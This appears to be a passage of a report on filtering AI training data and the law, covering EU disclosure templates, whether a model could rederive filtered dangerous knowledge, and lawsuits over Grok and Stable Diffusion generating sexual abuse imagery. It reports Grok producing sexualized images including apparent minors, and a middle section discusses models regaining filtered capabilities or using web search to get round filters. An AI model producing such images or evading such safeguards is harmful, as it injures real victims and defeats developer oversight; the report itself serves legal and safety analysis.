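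These statements support the claim that the developers applied filters. They give neither the filters' recall nor an upper bound on what remained, so they can't show that the data were clean. To their credit, the companies don't claim that the data were clean.

### What European rules ask for

The EU's AI Act requires developers of general-purpose models to publish a summary of their training content. The European Commission's *Explanatory Notice and Template for the Public Summary of Training Content* (2025) includes one field about removing content that is illegal under EU law, such as terrorist material. Developers give only a general description of their measures there, and they don't have to use the field to report a filter for lawful text about virology.

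OpenAI describes measures "intended to avoid or remove illegal content", which "may include" keyword rules, file fingerprints and classifiers. This describes OpenAI's aims, and would be true even if the filters missed a lot.

The template also misses some routes by which content can reach a model. Developers must name the publicly available models that generated synthetic data for them, but the European Commission excludes from this requirement the use of models to clean or enrich data, such as by writing text descriptions of images. According to Google's *Imagen 4 Model Card*, Gemini models wrote captions for Imagen's training images, which looks like this kind of enrichment. The template has a field for an existing model that the developer has modified, but no separate field for a borrowed component such as a text encoder.

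Larger companies are supposed to list the top 10 per cent of internet domains they collected from, ranked by amount of content. OpenAI instead names types of site, such as "community and general-interest sites", so an outsider can't look up a suspicious domain. The AI Office, which enforces the rule, can fine a developer up to 3 per cent of its worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. It may check that a developer has filled in the template correctly, but it doesn't check whether particular content was in the data.

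The AI Accountability Lab's *GPAI Training Transparency* project grades the summaries using a method from *Quality Assessment of Public Summary of Training Content for GPAI models* (Blankvoort, Pandit and Gahntz, 2026). The project found 80 summaries and identified 46 more models that seemed to need one.

| Model | Developer | Transparency | Usefulness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Apertus | Swiss AI Initiative | A | A+ |
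| Gemini 3 Pro | Google | C+ | C |
| GPT-6 Astra | OpenAI | C+ | D+ |
| Claude Mythos 5 and Fable 5 | Anthropic | C | D+ |
| Muse Spark | Meta | C | D+ |

The grades measure how well a developer has described its data, so a candid description of badly filtered data could earn a high one.

The European Commission's *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (2025) lists filtering and cleaning training data among its examples of suitable safety measures, according to *The EU's General Purpose AI Code of Practice*, a guide by the law firm BCLP. Companies that sign the code must give the AI Office a safety and security report before they put a model on the market. A developer could include its audit results in this report without publishing them.

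### Could a model work out what the filter removed?

Even if the data were clean, the model might still produce the kind of content that the developer filtered out. Researchers disagree about whether a capable enough model could rederive dangerous knowledge from permitted science.

One argument that a model could regain a filtered capability is that people first worked out every existing dangerous technology without a text that explained it. A model that understands the surrounding science and reasons well enough might do the same. Filters leave most of that science in place, and developers may even give it extra weight in training. Scientific and technical text made up about 24 per cent of Beam's pretraining. On a test of routine laboratory biology, Beam answered 48.5 per cent of the questions correctly, above the 33 per cent needed to beat the median expert.

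Sceptics of filtering add that a model with web search can look up what it doesn't know. To prevent that, a developer must either train the model not to seek out dangerous information or monitor what it does. If those safeguards work, they should also stop a model that already knows the information, which would make the filter unnecessary.

Defenders of filtering reply that if a whole pattern is missing from its training data, a model would have to invent it, which may be far harder than recalling it or adapting a familiar example. The people who developed these technologies also ran experiments, and reasoning can't replace some measurements. Safeguards may work for a model that people can use only through a company's service, but the company can't monitor a copy on someone else's computer. Gaps in the model's knowledge would still slow that person down, at least if the information is hard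 to find online.

Defenders of filtering also want companies that doubt it to show their evidence. Outsiders can't tell whether filtering itself failed or the company did it badly unless they know how thorough the filter was, whether the company replaced the deleted documents with harmless text on related subjects, and whether it tested the model on realistic tasks or textbook questions.

The published filtering experiments can't settle the dispute because their models were too weak to reason at length. The comparison of strong filtered and unfiltered models proposed earlier could settle it, if researchers audited the filtered data for missed examples, gave both models the same training in reasoning, and tested them offline with increasing amounts of reasoning time. If the filtered model caught up when given more time, and larger models caught up sooner, that would be strong evidence of rederivation.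 If it stayed behind at every time limit, that would support the defenders. Repeating the test with web search would show how much search can compensate for filtering.

This would be expensive but possible. Beam uses only 23.4 billion of its weights for each token, so pretraining it on 23.8 trillion tokens would cost about $5 million by the rule of thumb used earlier for the hypothetical $60 million model. Its reinforcement learning, which trains a model by rewarding successful attempts, used 10,500 processors for four weeks. At $2 per processor-hour, that is about $14 million. Two such models would therefore cost just under $40 million, not counting staff, failed runs or the higher price of newer processors.

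A cheaper experiment needs no filter. Researchers could ask an existing model to work out harmless laboratory methods first published after its developer stopped collecting data. As with the cartoon character Sprigatito, direct examples in the training data couldn't explain a success if the cutoff date was right. But researchers would have no matching unfiltered model to compare it with, so a failure might only mean that the problems were too hard.

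### Wording a claim accurately

An accurate claim names the category and the data covered, gives the error rates, and states what the developer doesn't know. With invented numbers, it might read:

> We ran a filter for [defined category] on all 2 billion documents that remained after deduplication, including synthetic and fine-tuning data, and removed 8 million. On real documents labelled by experts, the filter caught 91 per cent of prohibited examples. Independent readers checked 30,000 random documents from the filtered data and found no prohibited ones. The same readers caught 80 per cent of the test examples that our filter had missed. Allowing for the ones they would miss, our 95 per cent upper bound on what remains is 1.25 prohibited documents in 10,000, or about 250,000 in total. We did not examine the training data of the text encoder, which another company supplied. On questions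 about the category, the filtered model scored 31 per cent, an otherwise identical unfiltered model scored 52, and guessing would score 25. We tested both models without web search and after fine-tuning them on related harmless text. We do not claim that the model cannot produce this content, or that any such output would come from recombination.

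## When does the origin of a capability matter in law?

Whether the origin of a capability matters in law depends on what the claimant has to prove. A developer may be liable for holding illegal pictures even if its model learned nothing from them, or for a model that generates such pictures even if its training data contained none.

| Claim | Central question | Does origin matter? | Most useful evidence |
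|---|---|---|---|
| Holding illegal material | Did the developer knowingly possess it? | Yes, because direct exposure is the issue, whether or not it had any effect | Fingerprint matches, download records, internal messages |
| Producing or distributing illegal output | Did the developer knowingly make or send it? | Usually not | The output and the server logs |
| Negligence or defective design | Could the developer have foreseen and prevented the output? | Recombination is no excuse if it was foreseeable | Tests from before release, and comparisons with and without a safeguard |
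| Deception | Was a public statement false or misleading? | Only if the statement was about the data | The statement, the filter's records and an audit |
| Copyright infringement | Did someone copy a protected work? | Yes, for that particular work | Long matches and searches of the training data |

A developer's defense against one claim can support another claim against it. If a developer says its model must have combined adult pornography with ordinary photographs of children, it denies having held abuse images but also describes a risk it arguably should have foreseen.

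### Generated images in US criminal law

Three Tennessee plaintiffs quote the federal definition of child pornography in their *Class Action Complaint* (2026) against xAI, the company behind the chatbot Grok. A sexually explicit picture meets the definition in any of three cases:

- (A) Making it involved a real minor engaging in the conduct.
- (B) It is a computer image that is, or is indistinguishable from, one of a minor engaging in the conduct.
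- (C) Someone created or altered it so that an identifiable minor appears to be engaging in the conduct.

In New York v. Ferber (1982), the Supreme Court allowed states to ban real abuse images, largely because making them harms a child. In Ashcroft v. Free Speech Coalition (2002), it struck down an earlier and broader version of (B), which covered any picture that "appears to be" of a minor. The Court reasoned that a wholly virtual picture records no crime and that no child is harmed in making it. Congress adopted the present wording of (B) in 2003, along with a separate offence for obscene depictions of child abuse, which applies even if the child doesn't exist.

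The challengers in Ashcroft had not contested (C), and the Court did not rule on it. Under (C), it makes no difference how a model learned to produce images. In Doe v. Boland (2012), a federal appeals court upheld a $300,000 award against a lawyer who had made sexual images of two girls by manually combining harmless stock photographs of them with adult pornography.

Origin could matter more under (B). A defendant can usually defend against a charge based on (B) by proving that the picture was made without using any actual minor. If the picture came from a model trained on abuse images, a prosecutor could argue that real children were used. The prosecutor might even argue this about a model trained on ordinary family photographs, and if a court agreed, recombination would not help the defendant. Courts have not settled how this defense applies to training data.

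The obscenity offence raises a different constitutional question. In 2025, a federal judge in Wisconsin dismissed a charge of privately possessing obscene images that a man had allegedly made with Stable Diffusion, because an older Supreme Court ruling protects private possession of obscene material at home. The judge let the charges of producing and distributing the images stand, and the government appealed the dismissal. The dismissal did not depend on the model's training data.

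### Britain and the European Union

The UK's Protection of Children Act 1978 covers "pseudo-photographs", images that look like photographs, however they were made. A realistic generated picture of child abuse is therefore illegal whatever the model learned from.

The Crime and Policing Bill, which the UK government introduced in 2025, extends the law from pictures to models. It makes it an offence to make, adapt, possess or supply an image generator made or adapted for creating child abuse images, with a maximum sentence of five years. The test is what the generator was made or adapted for. Fine-tuning on abuse images would be strong evidence of that purpose, but prosecutors could also rely on other evidence, such as how someone advertised the model. A general image generator that can produce an illegal picture by recombining harmless examples doesn't obviously meet the test.

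In November 2025, the government proposed an amendment that would let ministers authorise AI developers and child-protection organisations to test models for this ability. Without such permission, a tester who generated an illegal image would commit an offence. Authorised testers could measure the prohibited category directly, instead of relying on a proxy as Creţu and colleagues had to do with children wearing glasses.

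EU law makes origin relevant in one narrow case. A 2011 directive requires member states to criminalize realistic images of child sexual abuse, including artificial ones. But each state may exempt someone who makes such images and keeps them only for private use, if there is no risk of the images spreading and the person used no real abuse material to make them. Like the American defence, this exemption raises the question of whether training a model on such material counts as using it. In 2024 the European Commission proposed a replacement directive that would explicitly cover AI-generated material.

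### What the LAION-5B finding proves

Thiel's 2023 Stanford study of this index of image links gives claimants their best public evidence of direct exposure. Thiel used the dataset's own safety scores to pick out entries likely to be explicit, then checked them against fingerprints of known abuse images and searched for similar pictures. He found 3,226 entries suspected of linking to abuse images, about one in 1.8 million, and outside specialists confirmed 1,008 of them. The true number was probably higher, since many links had stopped working and the fingerprint databases cover only images that someone has reported. The dataset's makers withdrew it and in 2024 released a version with 2,236 suspect links removed.

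This proves that the index pointed to abuse images. To prove that a particular developer possessed them, a claimant would have to show that the part of the index the developer used included those entries, that the developer downloaded the images while the links worked, and that it knew what they were. Because federal possession offences require knowledge, when a company learned of the problem and what it did with its copies afterwards could matter more than anything about the model.

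The finding doesn't show that the abuse images taught Stable Diffusion to produce more of them, since the index also contained material the model could have recombined. The low share of abuse images doesn't prove that they had no effect. A developer could lawfully retrain the model without the confirmed images, but comparing how often the original and retrained models generated abuse images would be illegal without authorisation.

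### The class action against SpaceXAI and Stability AI

The Tennessee plaintiffs sued xAI, now SpaceXAI, in March 2026. In July they amended their complaint to add two more plaintiffs and a second defendant, Stability AI, as Michigan Public's *Class action suit against AI makers over deepfake child sexual abuse material* (2026) reports. The plaintiffs allege that people they knew or were close to took ordinary photographs of them as minors and used the companies' models to turn these into sexual images.

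The claims for producing, distributing and possessing illegal images come under Masha's Law, a federal statute that lets victims recover at least $150,000. In the original *Class Action Complaint*, the plaintiffs state that the uploaded photographs were lawful and became illegal only when xAI's servers altered them. The likeness came from the upload, so these claims don't depend on the training data. To prove them, the plaintiffs need the generated files, server logs and evidence of which company's model the app called. They must also show that the company acted knowingly, which may be harder than showing what its servers did.

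xAI's position is that responsibility lies with the users. In July it sued a Grok user, Terry Harwood, and asked a court to make him cover the cost of lawsuits from his alleged victims. According to Techdirt's *xAI, Which Is Being Sued Over Grok's CSAM Problem, Sues a User* (2026), its filing points to terms of service that forbid sexualizing children, and to 73,604 reports it made in 2026 to the US clearing house for such material, leading to at least 244 arrests. ("CSAM" stands for child sexual abuse material.)

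The negligence and design claims depend on recombination. The plaintiffs allege that xAI's leaders knew that if Grok could produce explicit images of adults, it could also produce abuse images, because no one can stop an image model from "extrapolating different-aged content". They conclude that the only safe design is one that blocks all sexual content.

The experiments support part of this. Models readily combine familiar properties, and filtered models could still draw a child in glasses, so a developer could hardly call the risk unforeseeable. But the claim that "no one can stop" it goes further than the evidence, since filtering did make those pictures harder to get. The plaintiffs' design claim doesn't depend on that, because they allege only that other designs would have reduced the output. Under California's main test for complex products, once a claimant shows that the design caused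 the injury, the company has to prove that the design's benefits outweigh its risks.

The plaintiffs allege both origins in their claims against Stability AI. Lieff Cabraser, one of the law firms representing them, says the company allegedly trained early models on a dataset known to contain abuse images, and later dropped stronger restrictions because they had made a version unpopular. CyberScoop's *Deepfake CSAM lawsuit against xAI, Grok expands* quotes the amended complaint as saying that models "once capable of generating sexually explicit images" would foreseeably be used to make abuse images. Stability AI told NPR that any suggestion that safety isn't a top priority is "categorically wrong", and that it has robust safeguards. SpaceXAI did not respond to NPR.

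To connect the training data to these plaintiffs' injuries, their lawyers would first have to establish which Stability AI model the app used. Thiel's finding is relevant if it was a version of Stable Diffusion 1. If it was XL, the lawyers would have to get the training records through the court, because the company hasn't disclosed what that model trained on. They would also need to separate Stability AI's training from any fine-tuning by the app's makers.

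### The survivor's suit over Grok's training data

On 26 August 2026, a woman whose childhood abuse images have circulated for about two decades filed a class action against xAI. She alleges that Grok's training data included those images and that Grok then produced new ones of her. According to Tech Times UK's *Grok Allegedly Trained on Child Abuse Images* (2026), this is apparently the first publicly reported suit to accuse xAI of training on such material. The survivor wants damages and an order that xAI destroy any illegal material it holds, The Star's *Child abuse victim sues Musk's xAI over AI-generated images* (2026) reports.

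CyberScoop's *Former sexual abuse victims say Grok used their images, videos to train* reports that her lawyers rely on the well-known hash values of her images, which are fingerprints computed from the files. Investigators could compare these hashes with those of every file in xAI's training set without looking at the pictures. A match would be excellent evidence of direct exposure. But a newly generated picture has a new hash, so matches among posts on X, the social network that carries Grok, would show only that people had posted the old images there, not that Grok had generated any images or trained on hers.

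The lawsuit also alleges that the Canadian Centre for Child Protection identified generated images of her. If this is true, the images support the output claim more strongly than the training claim, because a user could have uploaded an old image and asked Grok to change it. Logs would show whether a picture was uploaded with the prompt. If Grok produced her recognizable likeness from text alone, and the prompt did not describe her closely, training would be a much better explanation.

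Her lawyers argue that xAI's terms treat public posts and Grok's own outputs as training data by default. This shows that the company gave itself permission to use this material, but not that it trained on any particular file. Law360's *XAI Trained Grok On Child Sex Abuse Images, Survivor Says* summarizes the further allegation that xAI recycles abusive outputs into training. If that is true, the origin of the capability could change between versions. One version might produce illegal pictures by recombination, and the next would then be trained directly on them.

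For the possession claim, the survivor would need to show that xAI knowingly had her images and that she suffered injury as a result. She wouldn't have to show that Grok learned anything from them. xAI did not respond to CyberScoop's request for comment. In January, months before the suit, its founder Elon Musk wrote that he knew of "literally zero" naked underage images made by Grok, and that Grok would refuse to produce anything illegal.

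### Suits about promises and outputs

Virginia and Oregon sued SpaceX on 23 November 2026. *Virginia and Oregon sue Musk's SpaceX over Grok's sexual deepfakes* (Stanciuc, 2026) describes these as the first such cases brought by US states. Both states accuse the company of misleading people about Grok's safety. Virginia's attorney general, Jay Jones, said that xAI and X had repeatedly told consumers they were protected from abuse, and that this was false.

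The states can test such a promise against what Grok produced without knowing where the ability came from. The original class action cites the Center for Countering Digital Hate, which reviewed a random sample of the 4.6 million images Grok made in 11 days. The center estimated that about 3 million were sexualized, including 23,000 that appeared to show children.

If a company promised that its training data contained no sexual images, a single confirmed image could make that promise false, even if the image had no effect on the model. A statement that gave the filter's error rate would still be true after the same discovery. Prohibited output alone would be weak evidence that either statement was false.

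Bloomberg Government's *Grok Maker xAI Faces Non-Consensual Sexual Deepfake Class Suit* reports on another class action, in which the plaintiffs allege that xAI didn't use standard methods to remove sexual and abusive content from its training data, and that Grok would have behaved differently if it had. The first claim can be checked against records, but the second is a counterfactual. The image experiments suggest that filtering would have reduced such output without eliminating it.

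Minnesota avoids the question by banning "nudification" technology outright. xAI challenged the law as a violation of free speech. Law360's *Musk's XAI Can't Block Minn. Ban On Image 'Nudification'* reports that a federal judge refused to block it, finding that the balance of interests "weighs heavily in favor of the state". A refusal at this early stage doesn't settle whether the law is constitutional.

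Other rulings have been procedural. In a proposed class action in San José over sexual deepfakes, KQED's *Elon Musk's AI Company Asks San José to Halt Lawsuit* reports that xAI asked the court to pause the case during related criminal proceedings and transfer it to Texas, which its terms of service specify as the venue for users' lawsuits. The judge let the plaintiffs keep their pseudonyms and, according to Law360's *Grok-Maker Can't Get Deepfake Suit Paused Or Transferred*, later denied both requests. None of these decisions addresses how Grok acquired its abilities.

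### What copyright courts have said about memorization

Courts have examined what a model retains from its training data more often in copyright cases than in other cases. Copyright forbids copying a particular work, so someone who independently creates something similar hasn't infringed it. A long, unpredictable match between a model's output and the work is therefore much more useful as evidence here than in a dispute about a whole category of material.

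In GEMA v. OpenAI, a German music rights society sued because ChatGPT had reproduced much of the lyrics of nine well-known songs in response to simple prompts. In November 2025, the Munich Regional Court ruled mostly for GEMA. OpenAI had trained on the lyrics, and the court considered the matching passages too long and complex to be a coincidence. It held that the models themselves contained copies of the lyrics, even though these existed only as numerical weights, and that the German exception for text and data mining did not cover such copies. It also held OpenAI, rather than its users, responsible for the output. The judgment was not final when announced, and OpenAI said it disagreed.

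A week earlier, the High Court in London had reached a different result in Getty Images v. Stability AI. During the trial, Getty had dropped its main claim about training because it lacked evidence that the training took place in the UK. It also dropped its copyright claim over the model's outputs. Its remaining copyright argument was that Stable Diffusion was itself an "infringing copy" that Stability AI had brought into the country. The judge rejected this because the model did not store or reproduce Getty's pictures. Getty later received permission to appeal on that point.

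The two decisions conflict less than they seem to, because the courts considered different questions. The Munich court had nine texts and outputs that matched them, while the London judge considered whether a model is a copy merely because its developer made copies to train it. If Getty had shown that the weights could reproduce a specific photograph, the judge would have faced a harder question.

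The judge did find limited trademark infringement, because early versions of Stable Diffusion had sometimes produced pictures with Getty or iStock watermarks. A distorted watermark is good evidence that a model trained on watermarked pictures, since nobody would expect it to invent one. But it doesn't identify a particular photograph, because many thousands of pictures carry the same mark.

Getty is also suing in California over the alleged copying of more than 12 million photographs. In April 2026 a federal judge let most of that case proceed, including the copyright claim, according to Bloomberg Law's *Getty's AI Copyright Suit Survives Stability's Bid for Dismissal* (2026). At this stage a judge decides only whether the allegations would be enough if true, so Getty still has to prove them.

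If criminal courts adopted the Munich court's reasoning, a model that had memorized an abuse image might count as containing a copy of it, and anyone who knowingly downloaded the weights could risk prosecution. Under the London court's reasoning, a model that had learned from such images without storing any would not contain a copy.

### Three legal tests of causation

Negligence and product liability claims require proof that the defendant's conduct caused the harm. The usual test, called but-for causation, is whether the harm would have happened without that conduct. In a civil case, the claimant has to show that it probably would not have.

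Whether a capability's origin matters in law depends on the conduct at issue, and so does the experiment needed. If the complaint is that a developer trained on direct examples, somebody has to retrain the model without them. If the complaint is that the developer released the model without an output filter, an expert can run the existing model with one and count what gets through, which costs far less. This may be one reason lawyers prefer to argue about safeguards rather than training data.

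The but-for test fails when two causes were each enough to produce the harm. In the standard example, two fires merge and burn down a house that either would have destroyed alone. Neither fire passes the test, because the house would have burned without it. Courts have instead asked whether each fire was a substantial factor in the harm. California's standard jury instruction defines a substantial factor as one that a reasonable person would consider to have contributed to the harm, and that was more than remote or trivial. Conduct normally doesn't qualify if the same harm would have happened without it, but courts drop that condition when independent causes were each enough to cause the harm. The class action plaintiffs call Grok's design a substantial factor in their injuries.

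In training, this would cover a model that could have learned dangerous instructions from either forum posts or textbooks. The textbooks are like a fire that started naturally, for which nobody is to blame. Courts have disagreed about whether that excuses the person responsible for the other fire, but in a well-known 1920 Minnesota case involving a railway, the court held that it did not.

But a fire counts as a cause only if it reached the house before the house burned down. The claimant would therefore need evidence that the model learned from the posts. Retraining can't supply that evidence, but records of when the model processed the posts would help, as would attribution scores based on the actual training updates.

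Responsibility is harder to assign when many small causes contribute to one harm. In Paroline v. United States (2014), a man had possessed two abuse images of a woman whose pictures thousands of others also had. Her losses came to nearly $3.4 million, and nobody could show that they would have been smaller without him. The Supreme Court held that he should pay an amount reflecting his relative role in causing the harm. Paroline concerned a statute on restitution in criminal cases, but a court could reason similarly about one of 500 pictures that together gave a model a capability. The court should not use the picture's influence score as its share of the effect, because the scores of near-duplicates can add up to far less than their joint effect.

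Toxic tort cases, in which people blame an illness on a chemical or a drug, often rely on a third test, which asks whether exposure more than doubled the risk. If it did, more than half of the cases among exposed people are beyond the number expected without exposure, and some courts infer from this that exposure probably caused any one case. In 1995, a federal appeals court required evidence of a doubled risk from people who claimed that Merrell Dow's morning-sickness drug had caused birth defects.

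The next table applies the test to the image models in Friedrich and colleagues' experiment. Each figure is the rate of unsafe output from models trained with flagged pictures, divided by the rate from models trained without them.

| Output counted | 1.2% of training pictures flagged | 9.6% flagged |
|---|---|---|
| All unsafe pictures | 1.2 | 1.6 |
| Nudity | 1.7 | 1.9 |
| Sexual content | 1.3 | 1.6 |
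| Violence | 1.1 | 1.4 |
| Hate | 0.8 | 2.1 |
| Self-harm | 0.8 | 2.6 |

Only hate and self-harm pass a strict doubling rule, and only at the higher level, where the evidence for both is weak. Nudity falls just short, although the evidence of an effect is much stronger. The rule would therefore reject a claim over direct exposure to nudity, even though the flagged pictures accounted for nearly half of the output at the higher level.

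It is also easy to misuse the rule by concluding from a ratio below two that the examples probably played no part. The attributable fraction is only a minimum for how often they contributed.

### Would a court admit attribution scores?

US federal judges decide whether a jury may hear an expert's opinion. Under Rule 702 of the Federal Rules of Evidence, the side calling the expert must show that the opinion more likely than not rests on sufficient facts and on a reliable method, reliably applied. In Daubert v. Merrell Dow (1993), an earlier stage of the morning-sickness litigation, the Supreme Court said judges can consider whether the method can be and has been tested, whether other experts have reviewed it, what its error rate is, whether standards control its use, and whether specialists generally accept it.

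Attribution methods do reasonably well on the first two, because researchers publish them in detail and test them by retraining. The error rate is a bigger problem, because it varied widely with the subject in Sindlinger and colleagues' tests on small models, and nobody knows it for a large commercial image generator. There are no agreed standards for choosing the method, the output or the cutoff, and different methods can rank the same examples very differently.

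The expert's opinion must also fit the question. An expert might testify that, of the examples searched, certain ones had the largest estimated effect on the model's tendency to produce a particular output. A judge could reasonably admit that, especially if the expert had chosen the method in advance and checked it on planted examples. But influence functions don't establish that the model would have lacked the ability without the examples the expert identified. In General Electric v. Joiner (1997), the Supreme Court allowed judges to exclude an opinion when there is too great a gap between the data and the conclusion.

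Hash matches should be much easier to admit, since investigators have used them for years and their meaning is narrow. A retraining experiment with several runs and a random-removal control also fits the rules well, because investigators can estimate its error rate from the runs. The other side would most likely object that the retrained models were too small or too different from the real one.

When the disputed examples are abuse images, even a sound method may be impossible to use. Gradient-based attribution requires the images, and a private expert has no general right to possess them. In federal criminal cases, such material must stay in the custody of the government or the court. The expert also cannot generate test images, even for use only as evidence. The lawyer in Doe v. Boland had to pay damages for his edited photographs, although he had made them as an expert witness for use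 as court exhibits.
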